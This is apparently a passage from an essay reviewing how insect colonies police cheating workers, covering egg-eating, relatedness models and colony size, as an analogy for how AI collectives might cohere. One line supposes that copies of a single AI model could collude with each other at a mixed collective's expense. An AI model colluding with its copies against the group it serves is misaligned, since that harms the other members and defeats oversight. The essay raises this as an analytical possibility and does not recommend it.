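A body's cells usually start as clones, but the workers of an insect colony are sisters or half-sisters, so their interests conflict. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay eggs that become sons, and those that do usually work less. Yet in honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand has active ovaries, and other workers police these few by eating nearly all the eggs they lay. Honeybee workers are related by only about 0.3 on average, so they are a good test of how far enforcement can make up for differing interests.

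### How an unmated worker can have sons

In these insects, fertilised eggs have chromosomes from both parents and become female, while unfertilised eggs have only the mother's chromosomes and become male. Biologists call this system haplodiploidy. Workers in most species cannot mate, but they still have functional ovaries, so they can lay unfertilised eggs that grow into sons.

According to Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, a honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, so five laying workers could replace the queen as the source of the 50 or so males that a colony might rear daily. The colony also loses labour when workers lay eggs. In queenless nests of one yellowjacket wasp species, observers never saw laying workers forage. When active, these workers mostly laid eggs or harassed others. In three wasp species, queenless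 colonies with laying workers were only 50 to 75% as productive as colonies of the same size with a queen, though the loss of the queen may explain part of the difference.

### When destroying a sister's egg pays

Whether a worker gains by eating another worker's egg depends on which male the colony rears in its place. Her relatedness to each possible male works out as follows:

- **Her own son.** She passes on half of her genes, so her relatedness to him is 1/2.
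- **The queen's son.** Half of the worker's genes came from the queen, who passes any one of them to a given son half of the time. The relatedness is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- **A sister's son.** The genes that two sisters share through the queen contribute 1/4 to their relatedness. Their fathers' genes contribute more if the fathers are the same male, because a male has only one set of chromosomes and puts all of it into every sperm. If the queen mated with *k* unrelated males who father equal numbers of daughters, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*k*, which adds 1/(2*k*). The sister passes half of her genes to her son, so the worker's relatedness to him is half of 1/4 + 1/(2*k*), or 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

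| Queen's mates (*k*) | Worker to sister | Worker to own son | Worker to queen's son | Worker to sister's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, and her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), where *k* is the number of males the queen mated with. If the queen mated once, more of a worker's genes are passed on when the colony rears her sister's son instead of the queen's. With two mates, she is equally related to both. With more than two, she is more closely related to the queen's sons, so relatedness alone favors eating other workers' eggs, provided that this takes little effort.

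A worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so a honeybee worker could gain both by laying eggs and by eating everyone else's. Because each worker benefits from policing the others, honeybees manage without the specially loyal police that Shulman thought emulated minds might need. The queen benefits too, however many mates she has, since she is related by 1/2 to her sons and by 1/4 to her grandsons. In species with small colonies, the queen often eats workers' eggs herself.

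The rule predicts policing in only a minority of ant species. Queens had more than two mates in a third of the species compared in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, and the median number of mates was 1.1.

### Egg removal in honeybees

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea in 1989 on honeybees, whose queens mate with 10 to 20 males. They put worker-laid and queen-laid eggs into colonies. A day later, 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs remained (45%), compared with 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%). Because more than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, they measured policing by relative survival. A worker-laid egg was 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg, which makes policing 98.5% effective.

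Figures from undisturbed colonies agree with this result, which moving eggs between colonies might have affected. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used genetic markers to estimate that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in colonies with a queen, although only about one worker in 10,000 lays any. About one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, so almost all of the workers' eggs must disappear before they become adults. Visscher concluded that cooperation in the hive depends on continuing conflict, in which some workers lay eggs and others remove them.

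Workers' eggs are generally viable, since queenless colonies rear a last batch of males from them. Honeybees also do not remove dead eggs laid by the queen, so Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject some biologists' suggestion that workers remove each other's eggs only because those eggs would never hatch.

### More effective policing, fewer laying workers

If policing discourages egg-laying, species with better policing should have fewer laying workers. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the only species with all the necessary data. They counted a worker as reproductive if dissection showed an egg at least half grown. Six of the ten species illustrate the pattern:

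| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% |

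Across all ten species, the correlation between how effective policing was and the share of reproductive workers was −0.94, and the link held after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Workers are equally related in the hornet and the tree wasp, but the hornet polices more effectively and has less than a third as many reproductive workers.

In colonies with a queen, more workers were reproductive in species with higher relatedness, seemingly contrary to Hamilton's rule. In queenless colonies, which do not police, more closely related workers showed more restraint, as the rule predicts. The difference probably arises because low relatedness encourages policing, which hides the effect of kinship on restraint.

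Ten species is a small sample, and causation could run partly in the other direction, because workers may catch a larger fraction of eggs when there are few to find. The comparison with queenless colonies also does not isolate the effect of policing, because a honeybee queen's pheromones keep workers' ovaries inactive, and a colony that loses its queen loses those pheromones too.

### Why few workers even try

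Policing does not physically prevent a worker from laying eggs. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call restraint "acquiescence" when it evolves because policing has made selfishness unprofitable. If other workers nearly always eat workers' eggs, selection over many generations favours workers that keep their ovaries inactive and spend their effort on the colony's young, even if they cannot foresee what would happen to their eggs.

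To see how much restraint kinship could produce alone, suppose that nobody polices. Each additional laying worker gains a smaller share of the colony's males and takes away a larger share of the remaining labour, so at some point laying no longer pays. In a large colony whose workers are related by *r*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers put that point at:

share of workers that lay = (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

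This gives 14% when the queen has one mate, 33% when she has two, and 54% for honeybees. The honeybee figure is not far above the 36% in queenless colonies, but it is hundreds of times higher than the share in colonies with a queen.

Policing lowers the gain from laying without changing the labour lost. In the model by Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, no worker gains by laying once the survival of workers' eggs, relative to the queen's, falls below:

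*q*(1 + 4*r*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of workers and *q* is the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one laid by a reproductive worker. For the hornet, with 400 workers, *q* = 2.5 and *r* = 0.67, the threshold is 2.3%, so policing has to be at least 97.7% effective. Its measured effectiveness is 98.0%, slightly more than required. Policing in the common wasp is also effective enough.

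Honeybee policing is not effective enough to meet this condition. With 35,000 workers, *q* = 25 and *r* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.16%, so policing would have to be more than 99.8% effective. Its measured effectiveness is 98.5%, which lets through about nine times as many eggs as the threshold allows. With that figure, the model's full formula gives a colony in which nearly half of the workers lay, because thousands of layers would outproduce the queen even if each lost almost all her eggs.

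The model therefore shows that policing can remove the incentive to cheat, but it does not fully explain why honeybee workers show so much restraint. It assumes that policing is equally effective however many eggs there are, and it leaves out attacks on laying workers, which also occur in honeybees. Laying may also harm the colony more than the model assumes. The formula also implies that if the queen's output grows more slowly than the number of workers, enforcement has to become more reliable as the group grows.

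In some ant species, nestmates punish a worker that lays eggs by attacking her until her ovaries shrink. When a worker of the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* challenges the breeding female, other workers hold the challenger down with her limbs spread, which ends the challenge.

### How much of the altruism is enforced

Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue that the extreme self-sacrifice in many of today's insect societies is enforced rather than voluntary, meaning that workers are more altruistic than selection would favour without coercion. In their view, most workers would still help without policing, as they do in queenless honeybee colonies, but a large minority would compete to reproduce.

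Workers also control which larvae become queens. A female larva would usually pass on more of her genes as a queen than as a worker, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that 56% of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers control the food and rear queens only in special large cells.

*Melipona* bees produce a wasteful surplus of queens because workers cannot control the larvae in this way. Future queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells with the same provisions. Up to 20% of females develop into queens, and workers soon kill the excess. A more detailed model in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* closely matches the numbers in eight *Melipona* species, with about 7 to 11% of females becoming queens. This is stronger evidence for enforcement than the egg-laying comparison alone, because it involves a different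 kind of cheating and the prediction holds where coercion is absent.

### Workers that escape the police

Enforcement also favours cheaters that can evade it. In rare lineages of "anarchistic" honeybees, workers reproduce even when the queen is present. These workers produce one of the queen's pheromones and lay eggs coated with high levels of queen-like chemicals, which presumably makes the eggs harder to recognise as worker-laid, according to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*.

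Common wasps may be harder to deceive. The same hormone seems to control both a female's fertility and the signals on her eggs, so a worker that made her eggs more queen-like might also start to smell fertile, and other workers could then detect her. But evolution could separate the two traits, which might make cheating possible.

Workers of the Cape honeybee, which lives in southern South Africa, are much more destructive cheaters. They can produce daughters without mating, because two nuclei inside the egg fuse and restore the second set of chromosomes. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that this happens in more than 99% of eggs from reproducing Cape workers and in less than 1% of unfertilised eggs in other honeybee populations. A Cape worker can therefore found a line of near-clones, each able to reproduce in the same way.

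Cape workers that enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies activate their ovaries, give off queen-like scents and lay eggs that escape policing. The host colony loses its queen, the parasites gradually take over and the colony eventually dies. Since 1990 these invasions have destroyed thousands of colonies a year. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* traces all the parasites in the hosts' range to a single ancestral worker, whose descendants have spread across about 275,000 square kilometres. The parasites are almost perfectly related to each other, but this does not protect the host colony, because the bees they cheat are not their close relatives. Copies of one AI model could pose a similar risk to a mixed collective if they cooperated with each other at its expense.

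Other workers exploit gaps in policing. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated queenless colonies, where policing has stopped so that the colony can rear its last males. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs. *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* describes honeybee workers that develop larger ovaries if they grow up while their colony has no queen. These rebels have more sons than normal workers, even in colonies with a queen.

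### Policing where queens mate only once

The relatedness rule cannot explain every case of policing. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, used genetic data from 50 species to test whether workers have more sons where relatedness favours worker reproduction. They found no significant link. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced less than 10% of the males. European hornet workers police each other's eggs although their queens mostly mate once.

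Hammond and Keller also pointed out that biologists had biased the earlier evidence by looking for policing mainly in species with multiply mated queens, because the theory predicted it there.

A larger analysis, which Ratnieks and Wenseleers summarise in reply, did find the predicted link. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. Policing was also more common in the first group. Relatedness therefore seems to matter, but the 14% figure also supports Hammond and Keller, because it means that most males are the queen's sons even where kinship favours workers' sons.

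Hammond and Keller explain policing by its effect on the colony's efficiency. If workers neglect the colony when they lay eggs, selection can favor policing even when it replaces closer relatives with more distant ones. Where the queen has one mate, a worker who eats a sister's egg replaces a nephew, related to her by 0.375, with a brother, related by 0.25. If only males are counted, the colony would have to rear 50% more of them to make up for this. The required gain is smaller if a harder-working colony also raises more new queens, to whom the worker is related by 0.75. Policing also occurs in the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, whose workers clone themselves, so even clones may need to limit how many of them reproduce.

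Another possibility is that policing began as competition. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, studied the buff-tailed bumblebee, whose queens mate once. Workers' male eggs were as viable as the queen's, but the bees ate nearly all the workers' eggs soon after they were laid and mostly spared the queen's. The queen, laying workers and non-laying workers all ate eggs. Zanette and colleagues think that laying workers first ate eggs to remove their own sons' rivals, and that policing by non-laying workers evolved later. If so, workers that cheat can still keep total cheating low by policing others. In this species, only about 5% of adult males are workers' sons.

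Neither relatedness nor efficiency fully explains some cases. In one colony of the red honey ant, 12 of 18 males were workers' sons, although the queen had mated with the equivalent of 3.5 males and relatedness therefore predicts policing. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* suggests that workers may escape detection in the species' scattered nest chambers, or that the queen's fertility was declining. Florida carpenter ants police only in large, established colonies, although relatedness stays the same as colonies grow and each lost worker matters most in small ones. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* notes that young colonies may not need policing, since their workers do not seem to reproduce.

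### Lifetime monogamy came first

Policing maintains cooperation in many modern colonies, but it probably did not produce the first workers. If a mother mates with one male for life, her daughter is related by 0.75 to sisters and 0.25 to brothers. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring. Staying to help therefore passes on more of her genes if it adds more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. With two fathers, the average relatedness falls to 0.375 and she would have to add more than 1.33 siblings per offspring, and with ten fathers, more than 1.8.

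Mating habits across species support this account. In bees and wasps with simpler societies, females generally mate with one male. According to *Positive selection in cytochrome P450 genes is associated with gonad phenotype*, multiple mating arose later and separately in several ant lineages, two wasp lineages and honeybees. The low relatedness that favours policing in honeybees was therefore probably absent when workers first evolved.

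Coercion by mothers might still have helped workers evolve. In 1974 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed that parents forced some offspring to become helpers, for example by underfeeding them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence for this and argue that most coercion in living species makes sense only once a society already has workers.

A recent simulation by Rees-Baylis and colleagues revived the idea that maternal coercion could have started helping. In the simulation, mothers could control how much food each offspring received, and small offspring could stay and help instead of leaving to breed. Workers evolved even without strict lifetime monogamy. In *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, da Silva (2024) objects that a mother gains from producing undersized young only if small offspring already tend to stay and help. Otherwise they leave, breed poorly and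 reduce her number of descendants. If this is right, coercion could have spread helping once it existed but could not have started it.

Honeybee societies began with closely related workers, but queens later evolved to mate with several males. Multiple mating has other benefits for the colony, but it lowered relatedness among workers from 0.75 to about 0.3. Without policing, this should have raised the share of workers that lay eggs from 14% to 54%. But it also gave workers a stronger reason to eat each other's eggs, and workers' sons now make up a far smaller share of males in honeybees than in the buff-tailed bumblebee, whose queens mate only once.

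## Whether suppressing cheaters makes groups larger and more successful

Millidge's comparison of AI minds with bodies depends on the claim that cells could form large bodies because something suppressed conflict among them. Honeybees seem to support this claim, since they have large colonies and very effective policing. But three explanations fit this pattern, and they differ in what should have evolved first.

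| Explanation | How it works | What evolves first |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression permits size | A group that loses less to conflict can support more members | Suppression |
| Size favours suppression | Members of a large group have less to gain from trying to breed, or cheaters do more damage there | Large groups |
| Common cause | Something else, such as growth from a single cell, both limits conflict and helps the group grow | The common cause |

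More than one of these can be true. For example, larger bodies give cancer more chances to arise, so growth favours better defences, which allow further growth.

### Enforcement, lifelong commitment and conflict

Ågren and colleagues give suppression the largest role. They found it at every level of the biological hierarchy, and it can evolve quickly. When a transposon called the P element spread through American fruit flies, the flies took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it. In the Great Eggfly butterfly, a bacterium that kills male eggs can reduce males to a few per cent of the population, but a gene that protects males can spread within a few generations.

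They also built six mathematical models, ranging from self-copying molecules in early cells to plants and their pollinators. In every model, selfish types evolve and damage cooperation if nothing stops them. Enforcement then evolves under a wide range of conditions, though less readily when it takes a lot of resources.

Enforcement can produce close cooperation even without kinship. The bobtail squid has a light organ containing glowing bacteria, which help it hunt and hide. The partners are unrelated, and each young squid has to acquire its own bacteria rather than inherit them. The squid admits only one species, *Vibrio fischeri*, and harms bacteria that fail to produce light. According to Ågren and colleagues, this removes nearly all selfish behaviour by the bacteria.

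These examples are good evidence that enforcement helps cooperation last, but they show less about how large groups become. Some of the alliances are as brief as a bee's visit to a flower. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their examples come only from systems where researchers have looked for enforcement.

Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, argue that the decisive step was lifelong commitment. They reserve "superorganism" for colonies whose members all belong for life to either a breeding caste or an unmated worker caste, as in most ants. They argue that such castes could evolve only in colonies founded by a pair that mated for life, just as complex bodies evolved only from single cells. A worker in such a family is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. If helping stayed even slightly more productive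 than breeding for long enough, the worker caste could become permanent even if nothing had reduced conflict first.

Boomsma and Gawne also argue that the remaining conflicts in a superorganism are over how to divide resources among offspring, and hardly affect how the colony obtains them. Workers with conflicting interests in which males to rear still share an interest in foraging, building and fighting disease. Policing mostly became more elaborate later, after queens began to mate with several males or colonies began to accept extra queens.

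They think colony size correlates with social evolution but does not always drive it. Some colonies with permanent castes are very small, while some paper wasps without them form very large colonies. Yet they also think suppression contributes to growth, and that superorganisms usually became larger because workers that can never mate do not compete to become queen.

Bourke replies to a later book by Boomsma, which made a similar case that conflict played only a minor role. Bourke agrees about the first bodies but not about the first insect colonies, where a young female in effect faced three choices:

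- **Whether to stay and help.** Here Bourke agrees with Boomsma that there is no conflict.
- **Whether to grow into a worker or a queen.** If she becomes a worker, a sister may become a queen in her place. She is related by 1/2 to her own offspring but by only 1/4 or 3/8 to her sister's, so she may gain by becoming a queen when the colony needs workers.
- **Whether to keep the ability to replace the queen.** If she takes over, she raises offspring instead of siblings and loses nothing. But the old queen gets grandchildren instead of children, and the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings.

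Boomsma's argument about relatedness covers only the choice to help. Whether a larva becomes a worker or a queen is also a source of conflict, but colonies may often not have needed to resolve it, because the queen or adult workers could control how larvae developed. In principle, however, a colony had to resolve the conflict over replacing the queen before its workers could become permanently committed.

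Colony growth can help resolve the conflict over who replaces the queen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the queen dies during a worker's lifetime, every worker is equally likely to succeed her, and a successor has 200 offspring. Keeping the ability to mate then gives a worker an expected 10 offspring in a colony of ten, but only 0.1 in a colony of a thousand. If it also means rearing one fewer sibling, the worker benefits overall only in the small colony.

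Bourke therefore expects size and suppression to reinforce each other. Resolving conflicts makes a colony more productive, which lets it grow, and growth leaves each worker with less to gain from competing. Bourke also suspects that conflict affects how well a group gathers resources, because workers that expect to lay eggs may work less and a cancer can disable a whole body. Lineages ruined by conflict would have died out, so living species may make conflict look less important than it was.

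### When a group evolves as one individual

In 2009 Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen argued mathematically that a group can be treated as a single individual with its own adaptations only if there is no selection within the group. If we ignore copying errors, the second term of Price's equation, E(W ΔZ), is then zero, and all evolutionary change comes from differences between groups.

The condition allows biologists to describe a group as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Gardner and Grafen showed six ways in which this description agrees with what happens to genes in clonal groups. For example, if every group does as well as possible, no gene becomes more common and no new mutation can spread. If all groups do equally badly, genes stay equally common at first, but a mutation that improved a group could spread. If some groups do better than others, genes associated with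 the better groups become more common.

Unrelated members can also meet the condition if something guarantees each the same expected number of offspring. But in the 2009 analysis, only four of the six links held for such groups. A useful mutation might first appear in scattered individuals, who might never form a group that benefited from it.

Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extended the theory to colonies with castes. In their model, each colony has one queen and any number of sterile workers. Only queens reproduce, so there is no selection within colonies, and the change in a gene's frequency due to natural selection is:

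Δp = Cov(w, p)

Here p measures how much of the gene the queen carries, and w is her colony's expected reproductive success relative to the average. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves.

But genes that act in workers can spread only if workers are related to their queen. Suppose a gene makes workers build better nests, and in the most successful colonies it is 20 percentage points more common among workers than average. If workers are related to their queen by 0.5, the queens of those colonies carry it 10 points more often than average. At a relatedness of 0.01, the difference is 0.2 points, so selection is 50 times weaker. At zero relatedness, the colony's success doesn't help the gene spread.

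Even low relatedness is therefore enough in principle, which helps explain how queens could begin to mate with many males while their colonies continued to evolve as units. The other requirements are strict. All six links fail if workers lay eggs that survive or if a colony has several queens, and Twyman and Gardner note that only some ants and stingless bees have been shown to meet the condition fully. Honeybees narrowly fail to meet it because about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

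A colony of ten can meet this condition as fully as a colony of ten million, so evolving as a unit does not by itself make a group large.

### Clonal and mixed groups of cells

The clearest comparison of groups with and without built-in shared interests is *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013), which covers 168 species of animals, plants, fungi, algae and microbes. It separates species whose groups form when new cells stay with their parent cell, and so are clones, from species whose cells gather from different places and may be unrelated. It then identifies which lineages have lost the ability to complete their life cycle as single cells.

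Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had done so, compared with none of the five that form groups by gathering. If nine of the 17 lineages had made this change at random, the chance that all nine would be clonal is less than 1%. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells.

The result for size is weaker. Clonal groups had on average about 100 times as many cells as non-clonal groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, because group size varied greatly and groups formed by cells gathering together have rarely evolved. A later comparison by Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin found no link between a strict single-cell bottleneck and the number of cells.

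These results fit the common-cause explanation well. Staying together after cell division prevents most conflict from arising, and it can also give the cells a shared developmental history, which may help them coordinate. Fisher and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the kinship explanation, because selection still has to favour specialised cells. If shared development helped bodies to grow, some of the advantage of being clones did not come from suppressing cheaters. Similarly, identical software could help AI copies coordinate whatever their goals.

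### Whether large ant colonies or sterile workers came first

Ants are better suited to testing the order of events, because their colonies vary enormously in size and organisation. Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014) found in *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants* that, in this group, which includes leafcutter ants, species with larger colonies have more varied workers and a greater size difference between workers and queens. But the causation could run in either direction.

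*Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used family trees of ant species to estimate whether large colonies or multiple worker castes came first. Of the 794 species in the data, about three-quarters have one type of worker and the rest have two to four. The ancestors of species that evolved several worker castes had colonies of about 1,025 workers, compared with about 280 for the ancestors of species that kept one. Both estimates are very uncertain, but two other methods also indicated that large colonies came first. The number of males a queen mated with was not a consistent cause.

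Worker castes are a sign of specialisation, however, not of suppression. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, studied whether workers can reproduce at all. They sorted 546 species by whether workers can mate and have daughters, can only have sons, or are completely sterile. Two methods gave partly different answers:

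| Method | Species | Large colonies favour loss of worker reproduction | Loss of worker reproduction favours large colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing causal models | 44 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating how often each trait changes | 124 | Yes, for the ability to mate | No |

Turner and colleagues found no support for either direction of causation when they compared completely sterile workers with all others. Overall, the evidence that growth leads workers to lose the ability to mate is fairly consistent, but the evidence that this loss leads to growth comes from one method and a small sample.

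Suppressing cheaters may also let colonies grow larger by making it safe to share food with nestmates who are no longer rivals. Many ants feed nestmates by regurgitating liquid into their mouths, which spreads food through the colony much as blood spreads it through a body. Meurville, Silvestro and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Ecological change and conflict reduction led to a social circulatory system in ants*, compared 212 species and found that this habit evolved mainly where workers had lost the ability to mate and produce daughters. The habit in turn made large colonies more likely.

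But Turner and colleagues point out that Meurville's team did not test whether large colonies caused workers to lose the ability to mate. Diet could also be a common cause, since sugary liquids such as nectar and aphid honeydew encouraged ants to share food by mouth and may have supported larger colonies. An explanation based on diet fitted the data about as well as one based on reduced conflict.

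Workers also reproduce less often than they are able to. In 58% of the species that Turner and colleagues classified, workers have some ability to reproduce, but in 95% of the 522 species with data on behaviour, they have no offspring in normal colonies with a queen. Colony sizes in Bell-Roberts's data range from 7 workers to nearly 15 million, and half of the species have 300 or fewer. Preventing workers from reproducing may therefore be necessary for a colony of millions, but it is clearly not sufficient.

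The reconstructions suggest that the ancestor of all ants probably lived in small colonies, where workers already left reproduction to the queen although they may still have been physically able to mate. Some lineages later evolved large colonies, and their workers then tended to lose the ability to mate. If so, suppression by behaviour came before large colonies, and permanent physical suppression mostly came after them. This order is far from certain, because the probability that the ancestral ant had small colonies is only about 80%, and the probability that its workers did not reproduce is only about 78%.

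### Argentine ant supercolonies

Argentine ants form the largest insect societies known, although nestmates are barely related. Trade has carried the species from South America to much of the world, and in its new range it forms supercolonies, whose members move between nests without fighting. In 2002 Giraud, Pedersen and Keller described one stretching about 6,000 km along the coast from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. Each nest has many queens, and two workers from one nest are hardly more alike genetically than two from distant parts of the supercolony.

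Worker sterility helps explain how such a society remains cooperative. Argentine ant workers do not appear to have offspring, so unlike honeybee workers, they cannot gain by neglecting the brood to lay eggs. Their sterility probably evolved when their ancestors lived in closer families, and it has persisted after the high relatedness that made it possible was lost.

But sterility does not stop workers from evolving to work less. Suppose a mutation makes workers lazy. In an ordinary colony, the queen is likely to carry it too, so she leaves fewer descendants and the mutation declines. In a supercolony, the queens who leave fewer offspring because of lazy workers are hardly more likely than other queens to carry the mutation, so selection can barely remove it. Twyman and Gardner's condition also fails, because queens in the same nest can compete to leave more offspring.

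Selection between supercolonies could preserve cooperation, because members of a supercolony attack ants from other supercolonies and are more closely related to each other than to those rivals. But supercolonies are few and rarely replace one another, so this selection is probably weak. Ants that form supercolonies also tend to be isolated species on recent branches of the family tree, which suggests that such lineages do not last long.

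In 2012 Cooling and colleagues reported that Argentine ants had disappeared or dwindled at about 40% of the sites they surveyed in New Zealand, and estimated that populations there last about 14 years. That is probably too little time for cooperation to decay through mutation, so disease or some other cause seems a more likely explanation for the collapses.

Supercolonies show that a group can become vast with almost no relatedness, at least for a time. But ants in Spain do not coordinate with ants in Italy. Each nest works with its neighbours, and a shared scent prevents fights between nests farther apart. Avoiding these fights saves workers and lets the ants live at high densities, but it involves much less coordination than Dai's company or Millidge's merged mind would need.

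Comparative studies often leave out these societies. Bell-Roberts's team excluded 112 species with unusual ways of life, including those with supercolonies. Turner's team also excluded supercolonies from its main analyses, but its comparison of causal models gave similar results when they were included.

### Whether unified groups displace looser ones

The AI argument requires both that suppression helps groups grow and that larger groups displace their competitors. Ants provide some evidence for the second claim. The lineages in which mouth-to-mouth feeding evolved now contain 86% of all ant species, and Meurville and colleagues estimate that new species accumulated faster after this behavior appeared. Argentine ants have driven out many native ants in places they have invaded.

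Yet ants that never adopted mouth-to-mouth feeding still make up 14% of ant species, about 130 million years after it first evolved. Tighter organisation can also be lost. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete worker sterility evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times. Meurville and colleagues found that lost reproductive ability almost never returns, so the number of reversals is still disputed.

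The figures below compare the mass of different kinds of organism. The ant figure is a 2022 estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues, and the others come from a 2018 survey by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo.

| Organisms | Carbon in living things (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Insects and other arthropods on land | 0.2 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Ants | 0.012 |

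Ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined, but they make up only about 6% of the mass of land arthropods, most of which do not live in colonies. Bacteria outweigh animals by about 35 to 1. This estimate of bacterial mass could be off by a factor of ten, mainly because many bacteria live deep underground and are hard to count, but even a tenth of it would exceed the mass of all animals.

Plants show how successful large bodies can be. They hold about 80% of all the carbon in living things, much of it in wood that lets them grow above their competitors and capture more light. But mass is a crude measure of success, because a tree can store carbon for centuries while a bacterium may live for only hours. Microbes have also survived alongside large bodies for hundreds of millions of years, which matters more for the AI argument. They live in places that no animal or tree can use, and large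 bodies have created new habitats for them, such as the gut and the squid's light organ.

Whether one group displaces another depends on whether they need the same resources. Suppose two kinds of ant start in equal numbers, eat the same limited food and nest in the same places, and one leaves 5% more descendants per generation. After 100 generations it will outnumber the other by about 130 to 1. If each kind also has a food that the other cannot eat, both can survive indefinitely, even if one cooperates much better than the other.

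Shulman's market resembles the first case, because every emulation has to use its wages to rent the same kind of hardware. Collectives that own their hardware, or do work in which large groups have no advantage, would be more like microbes, which have survived without being as coordinated as the bodies around them.

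## What suppression costs and when it pays

A group that uses resources to suppress cheaters has less left for growth, so suppression helps the group only if cheating would have done more harm than the loss of those resources. The biologist Steven Frank modeled this tradeoff mathematically. In the basic version of his model, groups whose members are least related benefit most from suppression.

### How much output competition destroys

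Suppose that the members of a group share a pasture. One that grazes harder than average gets more of the grass, but hard grazing also reduces how much grass grows. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, writes a member's fitness as:

w = (zᵢ / z)(1 − z)

Here zᵢ is how hard the member competes and z is the average for its group. The first factor is the member's share relative to an average member's. The second is the group's output per member, which is 1 if nobody competes and falls to 0 as z rises to 1.

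To find the stable level of competition, start with a group where everyone competes at level z, and let one member compete slightly harder.

- Its larger share raises its fitness at a rate of (1 − z)/z.
- Its relatives tend to inherit the same behaviour, so the group's average rises by r for every unit that the member's own level rises. A higher average lowers the group's output and makes the member's level less exceptional, which together reduce its fitness at a rate of r/z.
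- Competition stops increasing when the gain equals the loss, so (1 − z)/z = r/z, which gives z* = 1 − r.

The group's output at that point is 1 − z*, which equals r. If r = 0.25, members compete at a level of 0.75 and destroy three-quarters of what the group could have produced. If r = 1, they do not compete and output is 1.

Frank counts each member as part of its own group, so each member of a group of N strangers has a relatedness of 1/N to the group. Four strangers would therefore produce a quarter of their potential output, and a hundred would produce only 1%.

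### When policing spreads

Frank then lets members spend resources on policing. In the version in Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, if competing takes no effort, fitness becomes:

w = (1 − c aᵢ) × [a + (1 − a) zᵢ/z] × [1 − (1 − a) z]

A member invests aᵢ in policing and gives up c for each unit, and the group's average investment, a, is the fraction of competition that policing blocks. The first factor is what the member has left after policing. The second is its share of resources, given that the group divides a fraction a of them equally. The third is the group's output, which now falls only because of the competition that policing doesn't block.

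Now suppose that nobody polices, competition is at its stable level of 1 − r, and a rare mutant invests a small amount δ. Because relatives share the mutation, the group's average investment is rδ. This raises output from r to r[1 + δ(1 − r)], a proportional gain of δ(1 − r), while the mutant pays a proportional cost of about cδ. Policing therefore spreads if 1 − r > c, or:

r < 1 − c

Without policing, competition destroys a fraction 1 − r of potential output, so the condition means that policing must use up less output than it could save. Once policing begins to spread in this model, selection increases it until it blocks all competition. Output is then 1 − c at any relatedness. If c = 0.1, full policing raises output from 0.25 to 0.9 when r = 0.25, but only from 0.85 to 0.9 when r = 0.85. At r = 0.95 it would lower output, because close relatives already restrain themselves.

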